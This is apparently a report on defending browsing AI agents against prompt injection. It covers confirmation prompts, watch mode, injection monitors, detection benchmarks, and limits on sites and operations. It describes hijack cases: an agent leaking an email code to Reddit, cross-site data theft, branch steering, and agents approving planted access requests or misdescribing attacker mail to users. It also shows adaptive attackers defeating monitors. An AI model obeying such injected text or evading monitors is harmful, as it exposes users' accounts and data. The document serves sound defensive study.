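The user paying the joiner could refuse the payment only because the browser stopped to ask. Even a well-designed confirmation prompt would have been useless if the browser had not shown it. Developers and researchers have measured how often agents stop to ask and how often automated monitors detect an injection, mostly in tests without users.

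### Two ways to trigger a prompt

In many products, the agent's own model decides when to ask the user. It is trained to return a question instead of an action at certain points, and the software then waits for the answer. The model can use everything it has read, so it can recognise that a button labelled "Continue" will place an order. But it has also read any injected text, which can change what it believes the user wants and whether it sees a reason to ask.

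Alternatively, a program outside the agent can inspect each page or proposed action and pause the run, whatever the agent has concluded. The program may be a second model or apply a fixed rule, such as pausing on every banking site. Planted text can't alter a fixed rule, but the rule has to depend on something the program can detect reliably, such as a site's address. The effect of a click is harder to detect, because the same kind of click can submit a search or a payment.

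Developers also have to decide which actions an agent should ask about. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a copy of the instructions for OpenAI's Operator, which told the agent to ask before "the final step of any task with external side effects", but not before adding items to a cart or taking other intermediate steps. Under these instructions, the Comet agent could have treated its visits to the account page and the inbox as intermediate steps. If the hijacked agent was still following its instructions, it would have first asked before posting the Reddit reply, which is late but still in time to stop the reply.

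### How often OpenAI's agents asked

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the safety tests for a browsing agent released in January 2025. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI gave the agent 100 tasks like those the company expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or potentially severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

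OpenAI trained its agent to ask the user before taking actions that affect the outside world, and estimated that this cut the risk from the agent's mistakes by about 90%. In tests on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, the agent asked, on average, in 92% of the cases where it should have (its confirmation recall). Because the two figures are close, the 90% estimate may count a mistake as prevented once the agent asks about it, even though the user may still approve it.

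OpenAI has published similar figures for later agents. OpenAI (2025) repeated the test in May, when it moved Operator to its o3 model, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers ChatGPT Agent, which followed in July. The scores below for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, come second-hand from Tabbit's *OpenAI system card*, which marks them as unverified.

| Agent or model | All actions that need a prompt | Financial transactions | Other serious actions |
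|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | 92% | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| OpenAI's Operator with o3, May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not given separately |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% for high-stakes messages, 100% for changes to permissions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

Small differences between the rows mean little. In the July comparison, the two versions of OpenAI's Operator scored 90.8% and 92.1%, lower than the scores in their own reports. OpenAI also considers ChatGPT agent's score of 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation. Overall recall has not clearly improved since January 2025, but the agents ask almost every time before the most serious actions.

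The system cards for OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent don't report how often the agents asked unnecessarily. An agent that asked before every click would have perfect recall, but its users would quickly learn to approve without reading.

A more serious limitation for prompt injection is that OpenAI presents confirmation recall as a test of the agent's own mistakes, so the scores don't show how often a hijacked agent would ask. Suppose users refuse 60% of the out-of-line actions they are asked about, as in Yan's experiment. With 92% recall, they would stop 55% of all such actions. If an injection halved recall, they would stop 28%. Raising recall from 92% to 100% would stop only five more actions in every hundred, so once an agent asks reliably, most of the remaining risk comes from users approving actions they should refuse.

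The wording of the agent's question can affect the user's answer. OpenAI gives an example of an injection that its safeguards dealt with, in which a user asks the agent to check their email. The agent finds a message with a link to a survey and stops to ask whether it should continue, but it describes the message as an email "from you" about a survey "that you requested me to complete". The user has a chance to refuse, but the agent has presented the attacker's claim as fact. A user in a hurry may believe it, even though they would know that they requested no survey if they were paying attention.

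### When watch mode starts and stops

In OpenAI's Operator, watch mode applied on certain sites, such as email services, where a mistake could be especially harmful. It paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the run on returning. Watch mode doesn't depend on the agent deciding to ask the user about a particular action.

ChatGPT agent extended this protection. When the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode came on and stayed on for the rest of the run. In an attack like the one on Comet, if watch mode applied only in Gmail, the user could leave before the agent went back to Reddit and posted the code. With watch mode on until the end of the run, the agent could not post the reply unless the user was present.

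However, a task can require the user to be present long after the sensitive step is over, which removes much of the reason for delegating it. OpenAI said it might revisit the setting as its other safeguards improved.

Neither card reports whether users in watch mode noticed anything. OpenAI treats the mode itself as a safeguard and says it "covered" the one seriously concerning injection that the final Operator model still followed. "Covered" here means only that the user would have had to be present.

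### Results with attacks that developers already knew

OpenAI tested its Operator agent on 31 injection scenarios that had worked against earlier versions of the model. The attack success rate was 62% without safeguards, 47% when the only safeguard was written instructions to the model, and 23% for the final model. The o3 version reduced it to 20%, a difference of about one scenario. OpenAI's staff reviewed the final model's failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

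An automated monitor also checked the agent's screen and paused the run if it detected a possible injection. It caught all but one of 77 attempts that testers had created, and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, a false alarm rate of 0.34% per screen. If the errors were independent, about 15% of harmless 50-screen runs would contain at least one false alarm. The true share is probably lower, because false alarms tend to cluster on particular pages.

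In May 2025 OpenAI called this monitor the "primary layer of defense" and described confirmations, watch mode and refusals as base layers. OpenAI therefore relied mainly on software to detect injections, and on the person to respond when the software paused the run.

After one testing session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% in a day. Such quick updates are valuable, but the 99% covers only attacks that OpenAI had already found, and the monitor missed about a fifth of those before the update.

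The ChatGPT agent card gives no detection or false alarm rates for the monitors, but it reports the model's own resistance to each type of attack.

| What the injection tried to do | OpenAI's Operator, original | OpenAI's Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give irrelevant instructions | 82% resisted | 89% | 95% |
| Send out data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Fetch private data and then send it out | 58% | 75% | 67% |

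All three rows concern agents that view pages as images. In a separate test with artificial examples and a text-based browser, ChatGPT agent resisted 99.5% of attacks. OpenAI stresses that these figures exclude the product's other safeguards. Still, the model was weakest against transfers of private data, which are also the hardest for users to notice, and it did slightly worse on them than the o3 version of OpenAI's Operator.

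The newest figures, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), are much better. Resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from about one attempt in 27 to one in 476. An automated attacker called GPT-Red generated the attacks. OpenAI also uses the GPT-Red approach to train its models, so the result may be weaker evidence of resistance to attackers who work differently.

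An average success rate per attempt can also understate the risk when attackers can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 19% chance of at least one success. Some other published figures are for a different kind of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol against attacks typed directly into the chat. Attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often.

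### Detecting injections found on real websites

Developers write many of their test attacks themselves, and real attackers may write differently. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote the surrounding pages to protect people's privacy but left the injections unchanged. (This group, from Perplexity and Purdue University, is not the one that compared oversight strategies.)

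The collection contains 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 of them built around injections from live sites. The two pages in a pair are the same except that one contains the injection, so a detector can't score well merely by learning which topics or layouts go with attacks. About three quarters of the injections were in a paragraph of the page, a user's comment or the body of a shared document, where someone who read the whole page might have seen them.

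Each page comes in four views because browsing agents receive pages in different forms. The views are the page's HTML code, its text in Markdown with simple formatting, a screenshot, and an accessibility tree, which is the outline of text, buttons and labels that browsers prepare for screen readers. The researchers tested 16 general and specialised models on text, along with two small detectors of their own called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots.

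Each cell below gives the share of attacked pages caught, then the false alarm rate on clean pages. The first figure is reconstructed from the published accuracy scores and false alarm rates.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% | 93% / 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% | Not tested |
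| GPT-5.5 | 98% / 21.0% | 97% / 21.2% | 97% / 19.1% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4.0% | 77% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% / 45.9% | 88% / 33.3% | 90% / 26.4% | 83% / 28.1% |

The general models either flagged many clean pages or missed a substantial share of attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard largely avoided both problems on HTML. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with roughly $19 to $181 for the leading models, so using it to check every page is practical.

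Even its false-alarm rates would interrupt users often. If errors were independent, a harmless run that read 20 pages would set off at least one false alarm 24% of the time with HTML and 79% of the time with Markdown. A stricter setting reduces false alarms to about 1% of pages in all three text views, but lowers detection to roughly 84% on Markdown and the accessibility tree. Because attacks are rare, most alarms in everyday use would be false at either setting.

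A monitor also catches different attacks in different views. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three text views counted. Combining views this way also gives the model more chances to flag a clean page.

The results reveal little about how detection varies by language, because Chen and colleagues give no detection rates for individual languages. The collection covers dozens of languages, and in about a quarter of the pairs the injection shares no language with the page around it. But English appears in 89% of the injections, and the test set contains only 17 with Japanese and four with Hindi. A detector could therefore miss most Hindi injections without visibly changing its overall score.

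The method of collection may also make detection look easier than it is. Pages entered the collection because Perplexity's existing classifier flagged them or they matched certain text patterns, and three language models then voted on whether each contained an injection. An attack that none of these systems recognised would be missing. BrowseSafe-Guard also trained on pairs from the same collection, which probably gives it an advantage over the other models.

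The researchers then gave 15 of the models ordinary tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection when its only job was to look for one. GPT-6 Astra both flagged and followed the injection on 1.6% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.7%. This is a good reason to make detection a separate step, because a model may follow an injection during a task even if it can detect it. The instructions told the agents not to pause for confirmation, so the test gave users no chance to refuse.

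### When the attacker adapts

The tests so far mostly measure how well a defence handles a fixed set of attacks, but real attackers can revise an injection that fails. Chen and colleagues simulated this on 1,024 tasks, letting an attacking program make up to 64 attempts at each and learn from the agent's responses.

| Agent's model | First attempt, original injection | Within 64 attempts | Within 64 attempts, when the goal was to change something |
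|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The last column covers attacks that had to change something in the simulated accounts. The others only had to change the agent's answer, which was easier with every model. Confirmation prompts and action monitors therefore apply to the attacks that models already resist best, and they miss slanted answers because those involve no action to approve.

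GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look equally safe on the first attack attempt. Under repeated attack, their attack success rates differ by 30 percentage points, and by 63 points when the attacker has to change something. A low success rate for fixed attacks is therefore a poor guide to which agent will withstand a persistent attacker.

These rates may overstate the risk in one respect, because a real attacker may get less feedback than this program did. The Claude rows come from Perplexity's simulated environment and leave out any safeguards in Anthropic's own browser extension, so they aren't attack success rates for that product. GPT-6 Astra was not among the seven models attacked.

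BrowseSafe-Guard slowed the attacker but did not stop it. The researchers used it to screen pages for an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it replaced each page it flagged with a block notice.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

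The monitor blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, but it only delayed the adaptive attacker. It also caused about seven more harmless tasks in every hundred to fail. A delay can be useful if someone responds to the early alarms, but nobody did in this test, so the attacker could keep trying.

In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the monitor, the agent also completed the user's task, so a user judging by results would have noticed little.

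### Checking the action without reading the page

Hostile text can also mislead a monitor that reads it. In December 2025 Google described a design for Chrome that limits this exposure. A second model checks the browsing agent's proposed actions but receives only those actions, not the page. Chrome also requires the user's approval for purchases and sensitive sites.

In a case like the Comet attack, the second model would receive a proposal to open Gmail when the user had asked for a summary of a Reddit thread. It could flag the proposal without reading the comment that caused it, and the comment's author would have no direct way to send the second model instructions. This should work best against actions unrelated to the user's request.

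The restriction also removes information that the second model might need. An unexpected page may be a sensible detour for a reason that only the previous page explains. The second model also cannot detect a wrong account number in a proposed payment to the joiner, because the payment has the right purpose and probably the right amount. A slanted recommendation may involve no unusual action for the model to check.

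The browser imposes the mandatory approvals, so a hijacked agent can't skip them by deciding that the user has already agreed. They still depend on the browser recognising a purchase or a sensitive site, and then on the user recognising that something is wrong. In the joiner's case, the agent would have to pause for approval, but the user might still give it.

Google does not appear to have published detection or false alarm rates for either safeguard. The design is well reasoned, but it has no measured attack success rate to compare with those of other products.

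### Models that supervise a live run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how much a supervising model can improve an agent's run by judging actions as they come. The supervisors could read the whole run so far, unlike Chrome's second model. The agents worked in a simulated back office for an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders, corrected stock records and sent emails.

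Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it with another. It could step in only once per run and didn't know whether the run would succeed. To measure the effect, the researchers restored the shop to its state just before that action. They let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's replacement and five times from its own original action. The supervisor's score for a run was

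$$\text{net gain} = \text{success with replacement} - \text{success with original action} - 5 \text{ points}$$

The 5 points are a penalty for interrupting, and a supervisor that never stepped in scored zero. Comparing the two sets of continuations avoids crediting the supervisor for mistakes that the agent would have corrected anyway. The net gain is an average over 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

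| Supervisor | Net gain, in points | Gain on failing runs, before the charge | False alarms on succeeding runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 |

All five supervisors prevented a good deal of damage, and the difference between the top two could easily be due to chance. They stepped in on 306 of 310 failing runs but often failed to rescue them. Choosing a replacement that would save the task was harder than detecting that something needed to change. Supervising against hijacking may be easier, since stopping the run is often enough to prevent the harm.

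False alarms did little damage here because the agent usually completed the task anyway. But 71% of the runs were heading for failure, far more than in ordinary use. At the rates in the table, GPT-6 Luna's interruptions would do more harm than good if fewer than about 3% of runs were heading for failure. The harm would be greater if each interruption went to a person instead of a simulated agent.

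The supervisors could have used an agent's style to tell failing runs from successful ones, because every failing run came from one of three weaker agents, while a stronger agent produced 18 of the 25 successes. Canale and Soulis checked this with extra successful runs from the weaker agents. The supervisors raised false alarms in 5 of 59 reviews of the weaker agents' successes and 16 of 90 reviews of the stronger agent's. If they had relied on style, they would have raised false alarms more often for the weaker agents.

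Developers can't assume that a model good at explaining past failures will also be a good live monitor. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given the complete record of a failed run and the fact that it had failed, its corrections raised success by 45.2 points, compared with 30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. The other three models tested both ways showed no reliable difference.

The failures in *ReplayRCA* were ordinary errors, such as overlooking a policy change or omitting a required email. Some tasks contained deliberately misleading text, such as a false claim in a customer's ticket, but none contained injected instructions meant to hijack the agent. The results support using a second model to catch mistakes but don't provide a detection rate for prompt injection.

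### Sending the question to a named reviewer

When an agent works for a company, the person who started the run may be absent, or no one may have started it. The operator then has to decide who receives the agent's questions. Microsoft documents one arrangement in a preview feature of Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, and does not intend the feature for production use.

The operator names a reviewer in the settings. When the agent needs confirmation or missing information, the reviewer gets an email that identifies the agent, gives a deadline and links to the run's activity. The reviewer can answer yes or no by email, or open the activity panel to see what the agent has been doing. The run stays paused until someone answers, and stops if nobody does by the deadline.

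Stopping by default is sensible because an unread email can't count as approval. But legitimate tasks will fail when the reviewer is busy, which gives the operator a reason to want fewer questions.

The reviewer must know enough to answer the request. Microsoft notes that only the person who made the tool receives the requests and can see its detailed logs. If the tool runs with end users' credentials, the requests go to whoever set up the connection, provided the operator has also named that person as a supervisor. The maker may understand the software well but not know whether an accounts clerk meant to pay a particular supplier. The agent also writes the request that the reviewer sees in the email, so it is worth taking an extra minute to open the activity panel.

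The larger weakness is that the request for human review depends on the model's own behaviour, so even a careful reviewer can't help if a hijacked agent never asks. Microsoft warns that the agent may not ask when a person would want a pause, or may ask when none is needed, and it tells customers not to rely on human review as a "safety fail-safe". The agent might also ask for sensitive information that it shouldn't have, so reviewers should not reply with passwords or card numbers.

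An outside monitor can alert a reviewer without the agent's cooperation. When OpenAI uses Astra models internally, it monitors every run that uses tools, and it pages staff who can stop the work. It has added a system based on this one to its public deployment of GPT-6 Astra. An operator could combine a monitor with an agent that asks questions, sending the questions to the person who knows the task and the monitor's alarms to someone with the authority to shut the run down.

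## Tests of modes that limit what the agent can reach

A limit on what the agent can reach, set before the run, works even if the user has left the room and every monitor has missed the planted text. Confirmation prompts and automated monitors, by contrast, protect the user only if a person or a program recognises an attack while it is happening.

### Deciding before the attack

When the user or operator limits what the agent can reach, they make one decision before the agent reads any untrusted text, instead of watching it work and trying to recognise attacks. This is easier because they only have to judge what the task requires. Most people can say whether buying a kettle requires access to their inbox, but far fewer can tell whether a payment is going to the right account number. A limit also remains equally effective over thousands of runs, whereas people miss more attacks when attacks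 are rare.

The drawback is that limits block things the user wants as well. An agent without access to email can't use the discount code that the shop sent last week. Let *p* be the share of runs that attackers hijack, *b* the share of hijackings that the limit blocks, and *t* the share of harmless tasks that fail because of it. When hijackings are rare, the limit is worthwhile if

$$p \times b \times \text{harm of a hijacking} > t \times \text{cost of a failed task}$$

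Assuming, as before, that one run in 10,000 is hijacked, a limit that blocks every hijacking but makes 3% of tasks fail is worthwhile if a hijacking is more than 300 times as harmful as a failed task. A failed purchase may waste only a few minutes of the user's time, so such a limit is easy to justify for an agent that can reach a bank account.

### The rule that keeps sites apart

Browsers already enforce a strict limit of this kind on websites. Under the same-origin policy, a script can't read pages from a different origin, meaning a different combination of protocol, host name and port. If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the attacker's page can't read the balance. The policy also applies to frames, which can display content from another site within a page. If a frame contains an advertisement from another site, the advertisement and the page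 around it can't read each other.

A browsing agent gets around the same-origin policy without breaking into anything. It reads one site, keeps the text in the model's input, and then acts on another site, with the user's logins on both. If the user is logged in to email, a bank and a shop, the agent can carry information between all three. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) concludes that in such browsers the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

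Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats each website as a separate zone of trust with its own private data. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that existing AI browsers frequently violated this separation by moving data between sites, even in harmless use with no attacker. They built a mechanism that enforces the separation in an open-source AI browser and report that it preserves usefulness and adds little delay. But users sometimes want data to move between sites. A browser that enforced the separation without exceptions could not, for example, copy a shopping list from Gmail into an Amazon cart.

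### What the Washington tests found

Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven AI browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built small websites about an invented person called Alice and spread mentions of her favourite animals across them. If a page mentioned cats and a frame from another site mentioned horses, an answer that included horses showed that the agent had read across the boundary between sites. They also checked whether each agent would type into a page, first at the user's request and then in response to instructions on the page.

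| AI browser | Read a frame from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed at the user's request | Typed at the page's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
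| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

An attacker who wants to steal data across sites needs an agent that can read the data and send it somewhere. Edge's agent read other tabs freely but couldn't type, so it had no obvious way to pass the contents on. Atlas in agent mode could do both, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete theft. When the user asked for a summary of a page, the agent included the contents of a frame from another site, then entered the summary into a form that went to the attacker. The theft also worked in the other direction, from the surrounding page to a hostile frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider that direction more worrying, because sites often block pages with secrets from appearing inside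 other sites' frames, but those pages may well carry advertisements.

The researchers demonstrated cross-site theft only in Atlas, although some accounts say that an injection could make the agent read across sites in four of the seven browsers. The other three, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet, met the preconditions, so the theft would be possible if an injection succeeded. The researchers had no working injection for them, because their agents refused to follow the test page's instructions. Those refusals came from the models' training, not from how the browsers were built, so a more sophisticated injection might overcome them.

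Even the Atlas result, which concerns a discontinued product, comes from a simplified injection on the researchers' own sites. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end attack. The tests show which agents could reach data on other sites in early 2026, but not how often an attacker would get it.

A person who was watching might have caught the theft, because the agent typed into a form, which a summary doesn't require. Memory could carry false information between sites with fewer visible signs. Atlas, Chrome and Comet combined information from several sites in their chat histories. If the agent had read a fake bank page, it might later give the user the phone number from that page without doing anything unusual in the later run.

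The paper recommends that users avoid AI browsers. In later answers for the public, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise caution and warn particularly about Claude for Chrome, which could run its own code inside web pages. The University of Washington reported that the least risky browser they tested, Firefox AI Mode, was also the most limited. It received only the text of the page that the user asked it to summarize.

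### Limits that products offer

The simplest limit is logged-out mode. In the Washington tests, Atlas in agent mode saw personalised pages, and text the user had typed into them, only in its logged-in setting. Logged-out mode would have kept the Comet agent out of the inbox, but it can't protect anything the user has put into the request, and planted text can still bias the agent's answer. It also rules out every task that needs an account. Atlas kept the logged-in setting on once the user had chosen it, so someone who chose it to pay a bill could have left the agent with the same access when they later asked it to find a recipe.

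Chrome's agent can use logins, but site lists restrict where. In the design Google described in December 2025, the agent may read only sites related to the task, and may click and type on only some of those. An unrelated inbox would be on neither list. Roesner and Kohlbrenner find it unclear how the browser decides which sites are related, or whether hostile text could influence the decision. They did not test the lists, though Chrome's agent did read frames from another site in their tests.

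A site list can't stop an attack that stays on a permitted site. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* with WASP, a published set of test injections that includes attacks on GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code. Limiting only which sites the agent could reach blocked all five attacks that needed another site, but all 14 that misused the permitted site succeeded. When the researchers also limited which operations the agent could perform there, none of the 19 succeeded. They used their own enforcement system, not Chrome's, but any list of whole sites has the same weakness.

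Granting permission one site at a time has the same weakness, and the user has to answer more questions. The developer can instead decide which sites the agent may reach, as Anthropic does when it keeps Claude for Chrome off sensitive sites such as banks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documented containment for Comet beyond measures against prompt injection.

Read-only access stops the agent from sending emails, placing orders and changing settings, and it suits summaries and comparisons. It does not prevent slanted answers, and it may not prevent hidden data transfers, because opening a page sends a request to the site, and the requested address can contain data.

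OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in February 2026 to address that kind of leak, as an optional setting for people at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams. At launch, it restricted ChatGPT's browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request could carry data to an attacker's site, and it disabled features for which OpenAI could not give firm guarantees. It was available on business and institutional plans, with a consumer version to follow, so it may be more widely available now. Text planted in a stored page can still influence the answer. The restriction also rules out most of what people want from a browsing agent, such as booking a flight, which requires access to the live site.

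In October 2025, Meta published the "Agents Rule of Two" as guidance for choosing among such limits. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities in one session: processing untrusted content, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. The hijacked Comet agent had all three, because it read strangers' comments, opened the user's inbox and posted a reply. Logged-out mode removes access to private data, and read-only access removes most of the ability to change things. Untrusted content is the hardest to remove, because even a reputable shop publishes reviews by strangers.

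If a task needs all three abilities, Meta advises against letting the agent work unsupervised and suggests human approval as one safeguard. Relying on approval brings back the problem that limits were supposed to avoid, which is that people often approve actions they should refuse, as they did in Yan's experiment. The rule means the user judges fewer actions, which may reduce approval fatigue, but the user still has to judge actions in the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm.

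### Limiting operations as well as sites

A browser cannot easily limit what an agent does by restricting its clicks, because a click by itself doesn't show what effect it will have. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe ceLLMate, a system that checks network requests instead. To place an order with an online shop, for example, the browser has to send the shop a request with a recognisable address and form, whatever the agent clicks.

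The system needs a list that maps a site's requests to operations such as "view cart" and "place order". Meng and colleagues call this list an agent sitemap and expect the site's developers to provide it. The developers or another trusted party also writes policies that allow an operation, forbid it or allow it on a condition, such as a total of no more than $50. Before the run, a model reads the user's request, picks the policies that the task needs and fills in the amounts. The user can review and adjust these policies before confirming them. During the run, a browser extension blocks every request that the policies don't allow. Meng and colleagues consider Chrome's choice between reading and full access coarser than this.

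To test enforcement when the agent fully obeys the attacker, the researchers replaced the agent with scripts that carried out the attacker's goals directly, such as deleting projects and creating access credentials for the attacker. The user's tasks were to comment on a GitLab issue and to upvote one. The system chose the right policies for both tasks and blocked all 12 attacks.

This is strong evidence that the extension blocks forbidden requests, since the scripts did not depend on a model falling for an injection. But the test covered only one site and two simple tasks, and the researchers chose attacks that the policies prohibited. They did not report how many tasks a real agent completed under the limits. The checks added 7.25% to 15% to a 13.93-second sequence of page loads, depending on the size of the sitemap. Users would hardly notice the delay, because the agent's model usually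 takes much longer to choose its actions.

### When the agent clicks "approve"

Some operations deserve their own limit because their effects last after the agent's run ends. Many services have a consent screen where the account holder can give an outside program access to the account. These screens are designed for a person to read and click. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested what happens when a browsing agent clicks instead.

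In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. Text planted on the page presented an access request as an obstacle to the work, and the agent approved it. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and the agent registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs with agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. When the page contained harmless text instead, the agents took neither action in any of 92 runs.

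Hossen then added a check to the service. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the user's task authorizes, such as a named program and a named account. If the task is to summarize a page, the list is empty. When someone clicks "approve" on a request, the service compares it with the list and rejects it if the two don't match.

| | Attack runs in which the action completed | Authorized runs in which the action completed |
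|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73 of 73 | 19 of 19 |
| Instruction to the model, Claude Haiku 4.5 only | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Check at the service | 0 of 70 | 73 of 73 |

The check did not make the agents harder to fool. They sent the unauthorized request in all 70 runs, and often tried again after a rejection. In a further test, the user's task named one account while the page asked for access to another, with a name so similar that a person in a hurry could easily have missed the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected it each time. GPT-5.5 noticed the difference in all eight of its runs.

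However, in 49 of the 53 consent attacks that the check stopped, the agent's final answer still listed approving the access request as a next step for the user. Users who followed this advice would grant the access themselves, and a check that applies only to agents would not stop them. Hossen therefore recommends that services report their decisions directly to the user and that users treat the agent's summary as something a stranger may have influenced.

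The results come from a test service that received a correct list every time. A real service would have to know that an agent was using the session and receive the list through a channel that web pages can't alter. Users can't add this protection themselves, and it requires them to be specific in their requests. A request to "complete any pending setup tasks" authorizes no particular address, so the check would reject even a legitimate address until the user named it.

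### Planning before reading

An agent can also limit itself by committing to a plan before it reads anything an attacker could have written. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, split the agent into two models. The first, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task, including branches for situations that might arise. Ordinary software runs the program, and the second model gives it information from the screen, such as whether a cookie banner is visible or where a button is.

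Text on a page can influence the model that looks at the screen, but it cannot add an action to the program. This restriction would have stopped the Comet attack, however persuasive the comment was, even if nobody had recognised the injection.

Page content can still deceive the model that reads the screen and make the program take the wrong branch of its own code. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, a misleading advertisement caused the program's legitimate step for dismissing cookie banners to open another site. Checks by additional models did not reliably prevent branch steering.

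Zingrillo and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that branch steering worked in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary agent and in 89.5% against one that only planned in advance. Their system, COBRA, also limits the sites, operations and values that each branch of the plan may use. If the task depends on a sensitive detail that the request leaves out, COBRA asks the user for it during planning, before any hostile text can affect the question. None of the 199 attacks in their test succeeded against the full system. The team designed both the test and the defence, and assumed that the attacker couldn't see the plan or adapt to it.

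Planning blind makes the agent less useful. Foerster and colleagues tested their design with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 109 computer tasks, apparently the ones the unprotected agent had completed. The protected agent completed 28.4% of them in one attempt and 56.9% when allowed five. Their headline claim that the design retains up to 57% of performance therefore depends on five attempts and on someone recognising which one succeeded. That may be acceptable for editing a document, but a user can't safely let an agent try five times to buy something.

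Zingrillo and colleagues also allowed up to five attempts on each of 361 tasks, most of them in desktop programs.

| Models | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| UI-TARS, with GPT-5 as the planner under COBRA | 23.5% | 36.8% |

The small UI-TARS model did better under COBRA because GPT-5 did its planning, so its result doesn't show that COBRA can protect an agent without reducing its performance. With the same model in both roles, COBRA completed fewer tasks. Most of the loss probably comes from planning without seeing the screen, because COBRA with its limits kept 97% of the task success of an agent that only planned in advance. The limits blocked legitimate actions in only four of 138 harmless cases.

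If one run in 10,000 is hijacked and the defence stops every hijacking, the formula for a worthwhile limit implies that four wrong blocks in 138 are worth accepting once a hijacking is about 290 times as harmful as a failed task. For Sonnet 5's loss of 12.2 percentage points, a hijacking must be about 1,220 times as harmful. Limits on operations therefore suit many more tasks than blind planning does.

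Foerster and colleagues point out that the user can also approve an advance plan before the run. But their plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan covered situations that never arose. Few users could check such a plan. A short list of permitted sites, operations and amounts is much easier to judge.

### Buying a kettle under two kinds of access

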